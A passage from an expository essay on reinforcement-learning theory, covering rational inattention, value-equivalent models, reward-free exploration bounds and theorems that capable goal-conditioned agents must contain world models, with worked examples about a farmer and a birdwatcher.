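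The theory therefore predicts what kind of mistakes an agent will make, instead of simply assuming that people see the world with some random error. Sims (2005), in *Rational Inattention*, counts it as an advantage of his approach that the form of the error follows from the problem people are trying to solve. Two agents with the same capacity but different goals will misread different parts of the same noticeboard. Caplin, Dean and Leahy, in *Rationally Inattentive Behavior*, call the underlying property "Invariance under Compression", meaning that merging states that differ only in ways irrelevant to the payoffs leaves behaviour unchanged. They regard it as the mark of an ideal form of limited attention, from which real behaviour departs. For example, they note that people respond too little to incentives, which suggests that people's goals shape their attention less sharply than the formula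 implies.

An agent usually gives some attention to a fact that is even slightly useful to it. If a bit costs 0.5 points, a farmer who earns a tenth of a point for getting the price right would get it right 53% of the time. But an agent may ignore something that matters to it a lot. Suppose it rains only one day in ten. A farmer who always assumes a dry day is right 90% of the time without looking at the board, and by the theory he won't look at all unless a bit costs less than about 0.32 points. *Rational Inattention, Optimal Consideration Sets* develops this side of the theory, in which limited attention leads people to consider only some of their options. What the farmer ignores depends on both his goal and what he already expects.

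Engh (2026) rederives the main results using optimal transport, the mathematics of moving one distribution onto another as efficiently as possible, and extends them from short lists of actions to arbitrary sets of choices.

In all of these models, the agent already knows how its world works and lacks only information about the current state of that world. The farmer knows what rain does to hay, but not whether it will rain today. An agent that has to learn how its environment works must also decide how accurately to learn it.

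### Models that only need to get the value right

*The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Grimm, Barreto and colleagues, 2020) considers agents that learn a model of their environment and then plan with it. The usual approach is to make the model predict the next state as accurately as possible. The paper argues that an agent with limited capacity should use that capacity to predict what it needs for planning.

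A planner of this kind works with value functions. The value of a state *s* under a policy *π* is the total discounted reward the agent can expect if it starts in *s* and follows *π*. To compute values, the planner starts from any guess *v* and repeatedly replaces it with

*T*_π *v*(*s*) = expected value of [*r*(*s*, *a*) + *γv*(*s′*)]

where *a* is the action that *π* picks and *s′* is the next state. This operation, the Bellman update, converges to the true values if one repeats it often enough. The transition probabilities enter it only through the average value of the next state.

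Two models are value equivalent with respect to a set of policies Π and a set of functions *V* if they produce the same Bellman update for every policy in Π applied to every function in *V*. A planner that uses only those policies and functions gets the same results from either model, even if one of them is false. If a lake and a hill are worth the same to a birdwatcher, her model can overstate the chance of reaching the lake and understate the chance of reaching the hill by the same amount without changing her plans.

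An example in the paper has three states, which we can picture as the reed beds, the lake and the hill. The birdwatcher gets a point each time she arrives at the reed beds. From the lake or the hill, her next walk always takes her back to the reed beds. From the reed beds she can take an upper or a lower path, but because of the fog, either may lead to any of the three places. She can remember only one number per path. She can store a chance of reaching the lake, but then has to split the remaining probability equally between the reed beds and the hill.

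| | Reed beds | Lake | Hill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upper path, truth | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Upper path, model that best predicts where she will be | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Upper path, model that best predicts her score | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Lower path, truth and both models | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.4 |

The upper path is better because it brings her back to the reed beds more often. With the model that best predicts her position, she would estimate 0.3 for the upper path and 0.4 for the lower, and take the lower. With the model that best predicts her score, she estimates 0.5 for the upper path and 0.4 for the lower, and takes the upper. But this second model describes the town less accurately, since it implies that the upper path never leads to the lake, when it does so four times in ten. She will keep ending up at the lake, and correcting the model would not improve her score.

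If the cyclist borrowed this model to reach the lake as often as possible, he would take the lower path, which is the wrong one for him. The other model would have worked well for him.

This supplies the premise missing from the argument for false beliefs. A fixed amount of memory in a fixed format can force an agent to be wrong about something, and its goal then determines what it is wrong about. The format matters as much as the amount. The farmer could mark the price as unknown, but the birdwatcher's format doesn't let her leave the lake blank.

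### Why more uses leave fewer acceptable models

Without the one-number limit, the birdwatcher could store any probabilities for the upper path. Her score requires only that the chance of the reed beds be 0.6. The remaining 0.4 could be split in any way between the lake and the hill, so infinitely many models are acceptable. If the same model must also serve the cyclist, it needs the right chance for the lake, 0.4. Since the chances add up to 1, the hill must then get 0, which leaves only the true model. A third person who likes the reed beds and the lake equally adds no requirement, because a model with the right chance for each place also has the right sum of the two.

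The general result works the same way. Each policy in Π and each function in *V* adds conditions, and adding conditions can only remove models. The true model satisfies all of them, so it is always acceptable if the agent is able to represent it. If a model has to work for every policy and every function, the true one is the only one that does. Grimm and colleagues also bounded how fast the set shrinks. In an environment with *S* states and *A* actions where the agent knows the rewards, *m* independent policies and *k* independent functions leave at most

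*S*(*SA* − *mk*)

numbers in the model free. With 10 states and 4 actions, a full set of transition probabilities has 360 free numbers. Four policies that between them cover every action, with five independent functions, leave at most 200 of these free, and with ten functions they leave none. A single policy that always takes the same action in the same state still leaves 270 free with all ten functions, because it provides no evidence about the other three actions. (The formula's ceiling for this case, 300, is looser than it needs to be.)

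New goals are one source of new functions. Theorems about agents with many goals extend this idea to what such agents must know.

### What the experiments found

The 2020 paper tested the idea in small simulated environments. Four Rooms is a grid of 68 squares with a reward in one corner, and the agent's moves sometimes go astray. In Catch, which has 250 states, the agent slides a paddle to intercept a falling ball. The experimenters collected data by acting at random and trained two kinds of model on it, one to predict the next state and one to be value equivalent. They limited the capacity of both by requiring the table of transition probabilities to be a product of two smaller tables. Then they planned with each model and scored the resulting policy in the environment itself, over 30 runs.

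The value-equivalent models did better at every capacity, and their advantage was largest when capacity was most limited. Value-equivalent neural networks also did better in cart-pole, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart.

Because the data came from random actions, the goal could not affect what the agent saw, and the difference came entirely from what the model kept. The result is therefore evidence about representation, but not about exploration. In one set of tests, the functions in *V* were true value functions of random policies, which an agent that is still learning would not have. The researchers also never changed the goal after training, so they did not measure how badly a model built for one reward would work for another.

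A year later, in *Proper Value Equivalence*, Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2021) removed the need to choose functions by requiring only that a model give every policy in Π its correct value. They called such models proper value equivalent. With this change, many false models generally remain even if Π contains every possible policy, and the best policy in any of them is also best in the real environment. If part of the state has no effect on value, like the background of an image, a model can make any prediction about how that part changes.

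In Four Rooms, one such model gave every policy exactly the right value even though it allowed diagonal moves that the real environment forbids. An agent with this model could correctly evaluate every way of pursuing its goal and still be wrong about how it moves. So considering more ways to pursue one goal doesn't generally force an agent to learn how its environment works, but adding goals can.

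The researchers again restricted the models' capacity. They found that as capacity fell, models that had to be right only about deterministic policies, which always take the same action in the same state, outperformed models that had to be right about all policies. They also argued that MuZero, a DeepMind system for board games and Atari games, roughly learns a proper value-equivalent model for the policy it is following.

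These results show that a false model can be good enough for a goal. They do not imply that a capable agent will have one, because the true model is also good enough. If an agent has enough capacity for the true model, its goal gives it no reason to prefer either one. It might keep the true model because that model is simpler or because the agent learned it for another purpose.

### Choosing a model within a budget of bits

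Exact value equivalence may itself be too much for a small agent. Arumugam and Van Roy (2022), in *Deciding What to Model*, treated the choice of model as a problem of lossy compression, like shrinking a photograph by discarding detail that viewers won't miss. Rate-distortion theory, the branch of information theory for such problems, needs a source to compress and a measure of damage. Their source is the agent's uncertainty about its environment *M*. The damage from using a simplified environment *M̃* instead is the largest squared error it causes in any relevant Bellman update. The rate-distortion function is

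*R*(*D*) = the smallest *I*(*M*; *M̃*) that keeps the expected damage at or below *D*

which is the least information about the world that an agent needs in order to be wrong by no more than *D* in the ways that count. It also works in reverse. For an agent that can acquire and keep only *R* bits, *D*(*R*) is the smallest damage it can achieve.

Suppose the rain and the price were permanent unknown facts instead of changing daily. The farmer and the trader could then each reduce the damage to zero with one bit, but they would use it on different facts.

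Arumugam and Van Roy give the example of an environment made of many smaller ones that run in parallel, where the *n*th gives a reward of at most 1/*n* per step. A standard learning algorithm would keep trying to learn about all of them, but a limited agent would do better to learn the first few and ignore the rest. However, the many small rewards it ignores can still add up.

Their algorithm repeats these steps in every episode, meaning every fixed-length run in the environment:

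1. Work out the best compression of the environment, given current beliefs.
2. Draw one possible environment at random from those beliefs and compress it.
3. Find the best policy for the compressed environment and follow it.
4. Update beliefs about the full environment using what happened.

They measure the result by regret, which is how far the agent's performance falls short of the best possible. For an agent limited to *R* bits, they prove that expected regret over *K* episodes of *H* steps is at most

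√(*ΓKR*) + 2*K*(*H* + 1)√*D*(*R*)

where *Γ* limits how much squared regret the agent can suffer per bit it learns. The left-hand term is the cost of learning the simplified world. It grows with the square root of *K*, so its average per episode fades away. The right-hand term is the cost of having simplified, and the agent may go on paying it in every episode. A bigger budget makes the lasting cost smaller but the learning cost larger, because there is more to learn.

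One version of their method measures damage only by errors in the value of each action under the best policy. When the agent tolerates no damage, they prove that the simplified world depends on the real one only through those values. The agent therefore doesn't set out to learn anything about the environment that leaves those values unchanged. A different reward would give different values, and so could change what the agent sets out to learn.

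The algorithm is less direct as a description of a real bounded agent. It compresses the agent's target, but it does so by keeping beliefs about every possible full environment and updating them on everything it sees. An agent with the capacity to do this would have little need to compress its target. The proof also assumes that *Γ* exists. The paper contains no experiments and leaves open how to run the method on large problems.

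### Whether the agent must already know what matters

One worry about all these theories is that they are circular. The farmer stores the rain and ignores the price because he knows that rain affects his score and the price does not. If he had to find that out first, he would seem to need the same knowledge he was trying to avoid acquiring.

Rational inattention assumes that the agent already knows the payoff of every action in every state and is uncertain only about which state it is in, so it takes for granted that the agent knows which facts matter. The theory can allow for some doubt about relevance. A farmer who thinks there is one chance in ten that the price of grain will matter as much as the rain can give the price a tenth of the weight, as he would if he sold a little of his grain. But he can give no weight to a fact that has never occurred to him. The theory also penalises the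 agent for taking in information but not for working out which signal is best. Simon's followers raised this difficulty against treating limited reasoning as ordinary optimisation with a few added penalties.

The problem is worse for value equivalence, because the true value functions depend on the environment that the agent is trying to learn. The 2020 paper gives two answers to the question of how anyone could know the right policies and functions beforehand. First, an agent can represent only some functions, so a model that is right for those is as good for it as any other. Second, in some environments a planner's successive guesses at the value function fall into a small family of functions and stay there, so a model trained on the guesses as they are produced will gradually specialise in that family. In the three-place town, for instance, one update makes the lake and the hill equally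 valuable, and every later update keeps them equal.

Proper value equivalence requires specifying only policies, but training such a model still requires value functions, which take data and computation to learn. Grimm and colleagues show that an agent can use its current approximate values instead. The resulting error is at most a multiple of the error in those values plus a term the agent can estimate from experience, so this bound shrinks as the values improve. Arumugam and Van Roy have the agent recompute its learning target in every episode from its latest beliefs. They contrast this with an earlier method in which the designer had to tell the agent in advance what to learn.

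These answers turn the circle into a process over time, in which a rough model gives rough values and these show where the model needs to improve. The farmer could do the same with room for one bit. He could store the rain for a month and act on it, then store the price for a month and act on that, and keep whichever gave the better score. He would not need to know in advance which fact mattered, only how well he scored, so his goal would still determine what he ended up knowing.

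This works because the noticeboard shows only two facts. If it showed a million, spending a month on each would take him about eighty thousand years, so he would have to start with a guess and would probably stop at the first fact that helped. The circularity objection therefore doesn't refute the claim that goals affect what bounded agents learn, but what they learn also depends on their starting guess. Two farmers with the same goal and the same memory could start at different ends of the board and learn different things.

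## The cost of learning enough for any goal

The farmer had a score, so he could find out whether the rain or the price of wheat mattered. An agent that does not yet know its goal has no score, so to be ready for any goal it has to learn everything that might matter for some goal. Learning theorists have worked out how much more experience this takes. Their theorems put no limit on the agent's computation or memory, but the agent starts out not knowing how its environment behaves and has to find out by acting in it.

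### Three learning problems

The environment has *S* states and *A* actions, and the agent acts in episodes of *H* steps, starting afresh each time. Each step gives a reward between 0 and 1, so the total reward in an episode is at most *H*. After some number of episodes, the agent has to produce a policy whose expected total reward is within *ε* of the best possible. The theorems concern how many episodes it needs to do this with high probability.

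A newcomer exploring the town on foot may know from the start that she will score a point for every new bird. She may know only that someone has already printed 500 scoring sheets and will hand her one when she finishes exploring. Or she may have to be ready for any scoring sheet, even one that someone who has read her notebook writes to exploit her mistakes. Researchers call exploration reward-agnostic when the agent prepares for a fixed list of goals, and reward-free when it prepares for every possible goal. In both cases the agent sees no rewards while it explores, and it can't explore any further once it has its goal. The fixed list can be long, but its length must be polynomial in *S*, *A* and *H*, which means it grows no faster than some fixed power of their product.

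Ridel and Cohen (2026), in *Improved Bounds for Reward-Agnostic and Reward-Free Exploration*, compare the number of episodes that each problem takes. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the figures are:

| What the agent must be ready for | Episodes | Cost with 1,000 states, relative to one goal |
|---|---|---|
| One known goal | *SAH*³/*ε*² | 1 |
| Any goal on a fixed list | *SAH*³/*ε*², if *ε* is small enough | 1 |
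| Any goal at all | *S*²*AH*³/*ε*² | 1,000 |

No algorithm can improve on these figures by more than constant and logarithmic factors. Domingues and colleagues proved this for one goal in 2021. Their proof also covers the fixed list, since a list may contain only one goal. Ridel and Cohen proved it for every possible goal, as Li, Yan and colleagues had conjectured in *Minimax-Optimal Reward-Agnostic Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2023).

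With 1,000 states, preparing for any goal takes roughly 1,000 times as many episodes as preparing for one. If the agent has four actions in each state and ten steps in each episode, and may fall short by up to 0.1 points, the formulas give 400 million episodes for one known goal and 400 billion for any goal.

An agent without a goal still needs a reason to go to one place rather than another, so the algorithms give it temporary goals. *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (Jin, Simchowitz and colleagues, 2020) introduced the problem. Its algorithm has the agent practise reaching each state at each step, treating that as its only goal. The agent then collects data by following routes picked at random from those it has learned. It may neglect states that it could hardly ever reach, because they make little difference to any goal. Ridel and Cohen's algorithm rewards the agent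 more for actions it has tried less often. In both cases the agent's aim while exploring is to cover the whole environment.

### Where the extra factor of *S* comes from

An agent with one goal needs only the average value of the next state after each action, as with value equivalence. Estimating this average takes few trials, because the number needed depends on how accurate the estimate must be, not on how many next states there are.

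Suppose the newcomer follows a path in fog 10,000 times, and each time she is equally likely to come out at any of 1,000 places. She comes out at each place about ten times, give or take three. Suppose her goal gives a point for 500 places chosen before she set out. The true chance of scoring is 0.5, and her estimate will typically be off by about 0.005, because she has seen some of the 500 too often and others too seldom, and these errors mostly cancel.

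Now suppose somebody reads her notebook and writes a goal that gives a point for reaching any of the 500 places where she came out most often. Her estimates for those places all err on the high side, so she will put the chance of scoring at about 0.625 when it is still 0.5. If another path gave a chance of 0.55, she would wrongly reject it.

To reduce the error from 0.125 to 0.005, she would need about 640 times as many walks along the path. With 2,000 places, she would need twice as many walks as that. To be ready for every goal, she needs an accurate estimate of the whole distribution over next places, because a goal could depend on any part of it. The number of trials this takes grows in proportion to the number of places, *S*.

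Jin and colleagues turned this reasoning into a proof, which Ridel and Cohen extended. In their hardest environments, the agent already knows how to reach each of many junctions. Each action at a junction leads to one of many end states, with nearly equal probability. The goal may turn out to require reaching a particular junction and choosing the best action there, under any scoring of the end states. An episode passes through only one junction, so the agent has to study each one separately. The numbers of junctions and end states are both proportional to *S*, which is why *S* appears squared.

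Ridel and Cohen also let the agent wait at the start and the chances at each junction change from step to step, so the agent has to study each junction at about *H* different times. The end states keep giving reward for the rest of the episode, so a wrong choice loses about *H* times as much reward. The agent must therefore be *H* times as accurate, which takes *H*² times as many trials. There are about *SH* combinations of junction and time, with *A* actions at each, and each action needs *SH*²/*ε*² trials, for a total of about *S*²*AH*³/*ε*².

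### Why a long list of goals costs little more than one

The newcomer's error was 25 times the usual size on a goal that somebody wrote after reading her notebook. There are about 10²⁹⁹ ways to choose 500 places out of 1,000, and very few of them line up with her errors. If somebody had written down a million of them before she set out, her worst error on any of the million would typically be about 0.025, or five times the usual error. With a hundred million, it would rise only to about 0.029.

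Zhang, Ma and Singla (2020), in *Task-agnostic Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, proved that preparing for *N* goals on a fixed list multiplies the number of episodes by a factor that grows only with log *N*, whereas learning each goal from scratch would multiply it by *N*. Learning to reach any state at any step counts as *SH* goals (10,000 in the example above), so it also adds only a logarithmic factor. The extra factor of *S* is necessary only when the number of goals is exponential in *S*.

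A long list of goals has been shown to need about as many episodes as one goal only when *ε* is very small. Zhang and colleagues needed *H*² times as many episodes as the figure in the table. Li and colleagues removed that extra factor, but only for very small *ε*. Ridel and Cohen relaxed that restriction, but their bound still has a second term, *S*²*AH*⁴/*ε*, which is larger than the first unless *ε* is below about 1/(*SH*). In the example, that means scoring within 0.0001 points of the best possible, on a scale that goes up to 10. At the more ordinary accuracy of 0.1, the second term alone is 400 billion episodes, no fewer than preparing for every goal takes. The bound from Zhang and colleagues is lower there, at about 40 billion, but that is still 100 times the number needed for one known goal. At moderate accuracy, nobody has yet shown whether a long list needs more episodes than one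 goal.

An agent can also prepare for some infinite families of goals with little extra exploration. *Accommodating Picky Customers* (Wu and Braverman, 2020) studies agents that know their *d* objectives but learn only later how much weight to give each. The newcomer, for example, might know that she will care about birds and miles, but not in what ratio. Preparing for every ratio multiplies the exploration needed by at most about *d*, which is two in her case.

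Whether real goals can be listed in advance depends on where they come from. Li and colleagues think preparing for every possible reward can be overly conservative, since in many applications only a small number of rewards matter. Jin and colleagues consider designers who adjust a reward by trial and error until the system behaves as they want. Because these designers react to what the agent has learned to do, nobody could list their goals in advance.

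This weakens the bounded-agent objection in one respect. If an agent needs high accuracy and its possible goals are on a fixed list, limited data gives it little reason to specialise in one of them. In the hardest environments, even one known goal requires it to try every action in every state. But an agent with one goal may still learn less about the world than an agent with many, even if both need the same amount of data. Zhang and colleagues point out that an agent exploring for one task may neglect regions that matter only to other tasks. A single-minded agent, like the gambler who never tries arm B, will stay away from those regions if visiting them means giving up reward.

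### Environments whose states have features in common

So far, nothing the agent learned at the lake told it anything about the pond. Wagenmaker, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Reward-Free RL is No Harder Than Reward-Aware RL*, studied environments in which it would. They worked with linear Markov decision processes. A Markov decision process is the standard name for an environment with states, actions, transition probabilities and rewards. In a linear one, each action in each state has *d* features, *φ*₁(*s*, *a*) to *φ*_d(*s*, *a*), which the agent knows from the start. The transition probabilities are

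*P*(*s′* | *s*, *a*) = *φ*₁(*s*, *a*) *μ*₁(*s′*) + … + *φ*_d(*s*, *a*) *μ*_d(*s′*)

where the agent does not know the functions *μ*. Rewards are weighted sums of the same features.

In the simplest case, the features are proportions. If a walk is 70% riverside and 30% woodland, its chance of leading to any given next place is 70% of the riverside chance plus 30% of the woodland chance. The newcomer can then learn something about all riverside walks by taking any one of them, and the town could have infinitely many places without becoming harder to learn.

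Wagenmaker and colleagues found an algorithm that, when *ε* is small, needs about *d*²*H*⁵/*ε*² episodes to prepare for any such reward. They also proved that learning to pursue a single known reward can take at least about *d*²*H*²/*ε*² episodes. Both figures grow with *d*², so preparing for any goal is no harder than preparing for one, apart from the factors of *H*, which they conjecture can be made to match.

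The structure closes the gap between preparing for any goal and learning for a single one. Preparing for any goal takes less experience, because only errors in about *d* quantities can affect a goal, however many next states there are. A single goal takes more in the worst case. Wagenmaker and colleagues show this with a problem in which the agent chooses *d* numbers, with a limit on their combined size. Its chance of success is one half plus a weighted sum of those numbers, with unknown weights. The agent has infinitely many combinations to choose from and will pick whichever looks best, which may only look best because of errors in its estimates. Even with one goal, it therefore needs accurate estimates of all *d* weights together. The agent's own choice of action exposes its errors here, whereas exposing the newcomer's errors in the fog took a hostile choice of goal.

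The result therefore concerns only the hardest linear environments. A town with *S* unrelated places is also a linear environment, with *d* = *SA*, but learning enough for a known goal there takes a number of episodes proportional to *SA*, far below *d*². In that town, learning enough for every goal still takes a factor of *S* more episodes than learning enough for one.

The agent is also given the features. Knowing which walks are alike already means knowing a great deal about the town, and this knowledge helps with any goal that depends on those features. An agent that had to work out the features from its own experience might learn different ones for different goals.

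### From worst cases to real systems

The lower bound for reward-free exploration holds for every algorithm, however much computing power it uses. In some environments, an agent must explore more to prepare for every goal than to prepare for one. But those environments are unusual, because an action can lead almost anywhere with nearly equal chances. In a real town, a walk from the reed beds ends in one of a handful of places. If there are five, the reasoning about the fog gives an extra factor of about five instead of 1,000.

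The bounds also compare preparing for one goal with preparing for many, rather than comparing agents who each have a different goal, such as the birdwatcher and the cyclist. The formula for one known goal is the same for both and does not determine how much their knowledge would overlap.

The number of episodes doesn't measure the harm an agent does while exploring. A harmful action counts the same as a harmless one, and because each episode starts afresh, the agent can never get permanently trapped. In practice, exploring before anyone has specified a goal could do a lot of damage. The theorems also assume that the agent gets all its data by acting. An agent that already had a good map of its environment would need far fewer episodes, whatever its goal.

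The theorems don't cover most modern machine-learning systems. Ridel and Cohen deal only with environments that have a finite number of states, and leave experiments to future work. The linear result depends on having the right features. In his survey *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*, Steier (2026) concludes that guarantees are largely absent for neural networks as practitioners usually train them. He warns that applying the linear bounds to features from an arbitrary deep network can create false confidence in a policy that performs poorly. So neither the 400 billion episodes nor the factor of 1,000 is an estimate for any actual system.

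## What pursuing many goals forces an agent to know

The strongest formal reply to the bounded-agent objection considers an agent already good at many goals. If no agent can be good at enough different goals without an accurate model of how the environment responds to each action, then the birdwatcher and the cyclist can know different things only because each is good at so little. Two agents with wide abilities would need much the same world model, even if their final goals were opposite. Since 2025, several researchers have proved versions of this, though only for rather special goals.

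### The Good Regulator theorem

The idea goes back to Roger Conant and Ross Ashby, who in 1970 published *Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system*. A regulator keeps a system's outcomes steady, as a lake keeper does by adjusting a sluice gate to hold the water at a constant level. The title is a bold claim, and people often cite the paper as proof that anything able to control a system must contain a model of it.

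Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, argue that Conant and Ashby's theorem proves much less than it seems to. Under several strong assumptions, a regulator that makes outcomes as predictable as possible must follow a fixed rule, or deterministic policy. If two gate settings lead to different water levels in a lake, a keeper who tosses a coin between them adds variation that he could have avoided. Conant and Ashby count the fixed rule as a model of the lake, but the rule could be to take the same action in every situation. If the lake stays level whenever the gate is shut, the best keeper always leaves it shut, and his rule counts as a model even if he doesn't know that rain raises the lake. Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, points to the same flaw and adds that a constant policy can be enough for immediate control but fails once an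 agent has to coordinate many steps.

### Reading an agent's beliefs from its bets

Richens and colleagues at Google DeepMind replaced the regulator with a goal-conditioned agent, which takes a goal as input and acts to achieve it. The newcomer to the town would be such an agent if she could follow any written instruction about it. In their setting, she always knows where she is, the number of places is finite, the probabilities of where each action leads never change, and she can get from any place to any other.

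An instruction lists things to do in order, such as reaching the lake eventually and then being at the reed beds one step later. The number of items is the goal's depth, *n*. An instruction can also offer several lists and count as achieved if the agent completes any of them. If her failure rate is *δ*, her chance of achieving each goal of depth *n* or less must be at least 1 − *δ* times the best possible chance for that goal. This definition doesn't depend on how she learned or whether she reasons.

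The proof uses instructions that force her to bet. Take the foggy upper path from the reed beds, which leads to the lake with probability 0.4. She must walk it ten times, and she succeeds in either of two ways:

- she starts by turning left, and then reaches the lake at most *k* times out of ten
- she starts by turning right, and then reaches the lake more than *k* times out of ten

The first turn only commits her to one of the bets. It doesn't affect her later chances, since she can always get back to the reed beds.

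| *k* | Chance of at most *k* | Chance of more than *k* | Better first turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.17 | 0.83 | Right |
| 3 | 0.38 | 0.62 | Right |
| 4 | 0.63 | 0.37 | Left |
| 5 | 0.83 | 0.17 | Left |

If she is good at these goals, she switches from right to left at *k* = 4. Someone who sees only her first turns can infer that she acts as if the chance were about 0.4. If she acted as if it were 0.6, she would switch at 6. Repeating this for every combination of state, action and next state gives an estimate of all the transition probabilities from her behaviour alone.

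The birdwatcher's value-equivalent model was false but ideal for predicting her score. It gave this path no chance of leading to the lake, so she would turn left even at *k* = 0, betting that she would never see the lake in ten walks. She would win that bet about six times in a thousand, and the other bet would win the rest of the time. Her mistake makes no difference to her birdwatching, but it prevents her from achieving a low failure rate on the betting goals.

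### How accurate the model has to be

If the agent's failure rate is at most *δ* on all goals of depth *n*, Richens and colleagues prove that the estimate *P̂* of any transition probability *P* satisfies

|*P̂* − *P*| ≤ √(2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − *δ*))).

Each attempt uses two items on the list, one for getting to the starting place and taking the action and one for the result. The first turn uses one more, so a depth of *n* = 50 allows 24 attempts. At this depth, with *δ* = 0.04 and *P* = 0.5, the error is at most about 0.10.

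Deeper goals require more accurate beliefs. With ten attempts, a newcomer who believed the chance of reaching the lake was 0.42 would make the same bets as one who knew it was 0.40. With 1,000 attempts, some of her bets would be wrong. At *k* = 410 she would bet on more than 410 arrivals because she expects 420, and she would win about one time in four, while the opposite bet would win three times in four. For any failure rate below 1, the error in the formula shrinks to zero as the depth grows. Richens and colleagues conclude that even an agent with a failure rate close to 1 must have an accurate model, if its chance of success on every long goal stays above some fixed fraction of the best possible chance. But at *δ* = 0.9, reducing the error for *P* = 0.5 to 0.01 takes a depth of about 50,000.

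For rare events, the formula allows errors larger than the probability itself. When *P* = 0.001, the allowed error is about 0.0065, more than six times *P*. This is because an event with less than about a 2.8% chance of happening on each attempt will more likely than not fail to happen in 24 attempts. The best first turn is then left for every *k*, whether the true chance is one in forty, one in a thousand or zero. Distinguishing one in a thousand from zero with these bets takes at least 693 attempts, which means a depth of 1,387.

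The formula covers only this kind of bet, and an agent that was good at every goal of depth 50 would face harder ones. It might have to choose between making the one-in-a-thousand event happen once and reaching the lake eight times in a row, which has a chance of about one in 1,500. To choose well, it would need some idea of how rare the event is. But Richens and colleagues acknowledge that, at any fixed depth, some transitions can be so unlikely that the agent doesn't have to learn them.

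They tested the method on a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions, in which each action in each state had at most five possible results. The agents learned from records of random behaviour 500 to 10,000 steps long, with ten agents for each length. At depth 50, the average error in the recovered probabilities fell from 0.157 for the agents with the shortest records to 0.034 for those with the longest. The agents always failed completely at some goals, so the formula guaranteed nothing about them, but the method still worked. For the longest records, the error was 0.031 at depth 200 and did not improve with deeper goals. This is probably about as accurate as the agents' own models, since 10,000 steps give roughly 100 tries of each action in each state.

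These agents had a world model by design and planned with it, although the method used only their actions. The experiment therefore shows that one can recover a model from an agent's choices in a small environment. It does not test whether agents built without a model acquire one as they become competent. The data came from random behaviour, so the agents' goals did not influence what they saw.

### Which goals the proof needs

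An agent that cares only about the next step needs no such model. Richens and colleagues prove that even if an agent is perfect at every immediate goal, its policy implies no limit on any single transition probability. To be at the lake one step from now, the newcomer only has to know that the upper path is likelier to lead there than the lower path. She should make the same choice whether the chances are 0.4 and 0.2 or 0.9 and 0.8. She has to know how her options compare for each destination, but not how likely each one is to get her there.

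At greater depths, the agent doesn't have to be good at every goal, because the proof uses only as many goals for each transition probability as there are values of *k* to try. Richens and colleagues infer that an agent that can do certain sets of simple tasks knows enough, in principle, to do any task. An agent with an accurate model can plan for a new goal without further experience, so it would have nothing more to learn about its environment if its goal were replaced. Richens and colleagues suggest that training on many tasks could produce implicit world models, including in large language models.

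This helps the reply, because an agent would not need to have practised everything to know everything. But the set is small only in comparison with all possible goals. The environment with 20 states and 5 actions has 2,000 possible transitions, and with 24 attempts and 25 values of *k* for each transition, the proof uses 50,000 goals. The set includes at least one goal about every fact that the proof shows the agent must know. Without the goals about the quarry, the proof would not show anything about what the agent knows of the quarry.

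Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026) object in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* that these goals feel unnatural, and that being good at them amounts to modelling the individual transition probabilities. A single final goal does bring many subgoals. To see a lot of species, the birdwatcher must catch buses, read tide tables and borrow boats, and much of what she learns this way would also be useful to the cyclist. But wanting to see a lot of species gives her no reason to become good at arriving at the lake no more than three times in ten.

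The theorem also shows that competence requires knowledge, but a bounded agent may have neither. The farmer who can store only one bit could not be right about both the rain and the price of wheat, so he would fail any test that required both, and the theorem would not apply to him. This is consistent with the objection, which already implies that an agent will do badly at goals that require knowledge it lacks.

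Even an agent that is perfectly competent at all these goals may not know some facts about its environment. Suppose that the mist and the wind in the town always change together, and that one causes the other. The newcomer can know the exact chance of every combination without knowing which is the cause. Richens had earlier proved, with Tom Everitt, that agents able to adapt to enough changes in their environment must have learned a causal model of it, and the 2025 paper concludes that adapting to new environments requires strictly more knowledge than adapting to new goals. Nayebi proves that the transition probabilities do not, in general, determine what would have happened on the same occasion if the agent had acted differently. Richens and colleagues claim only to have shown that the agent's policy encodes a model. The agent may not use the model to plan, and they make no deeper claim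 about what it knows. A newcomer who had memorised the right first turn for every bet would meet their definition.

### Agents that are good only on average

In the original theorem, one complete failure on a test goal raises *δ* to 1 and makes the formula empty. Nayebi requires only that the agent's shortfall be small on average, and allows it to choose at random. Suppose the newcomer picks the worse of two bets with probability *w*. Her shortfall, as a share of the best possible chance, is

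*w* × (better chance − worse chance) / better chance.

At *k* = 3 in the table above, always picking the worse bet gives a shortfall of 0.38, so an agent with a small shortfall can seldom be wrong about lopsided bets. On a bet of 51 to 49, always being wrong gives a shortfall of less than 0.04, so mistakes on nearly even bets add little to the shortfall.

From this Nayebi derives a limit on the average error over all transitions. For one choice of a free constant in the proof, and *m* attempts per bet, the limit is about

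1.73/√*m* + 1.5 × (average shortfall)

plus a term that shrinks in proportion to 1/*m*. With 10,000 attempts and an average shortfall of 0.04, this comes to about 0.08. Further attempts reduce the first part but not the second, and no choice of the constant brings the multiplier 1.5 down to 1. In the theorem of Richens and colleagues, by contrast, greater depth alone drives the error to zero.

This difference matters for the reply to the objection. Suppose that 4% of the test goals concern the quarry, and that the newcomer tosses a coin for each of them. With many attempts per bet, she loses about half of what she could have won on those goals, which adds only about 0.02 to her average shortfall. So she can be excellent on average and know nothing about the quarry, however deep the goals are. This average weights every transition equally, but an agent's actual goals might give the quarry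 less weight, or none.

Nayebi states that no theorem of this kind can show that an agent must draw a distinction its goals never test. "Necessity is task-relative", and a different set of tests selects for different internal structure.

He also covers agents that cannot see which state they are in. Two towns with different hidden workings may then look the same to the agent in every test, so nobody can recover the true transition probabilities from its behaviour. Nayebi asks instead what the agent must be able to predict about its own future observations, such as whether it will hear water if it takes the hill road and then turns left. An agent with a small average shortfall on such bets must get the lopsided ones mostly right, but it need not know the odds, because it would bet on hearing water whether the chance were 0.6 or 0.9. To recover the probability, Nayebi makes the agent choose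 between betting on the water and entering lotteries with various known odds. With ten lotteries and an average shortfall of half a percent, the typical error in the recovered probability is at most about 0.11.

### Agents that choose at random or see little

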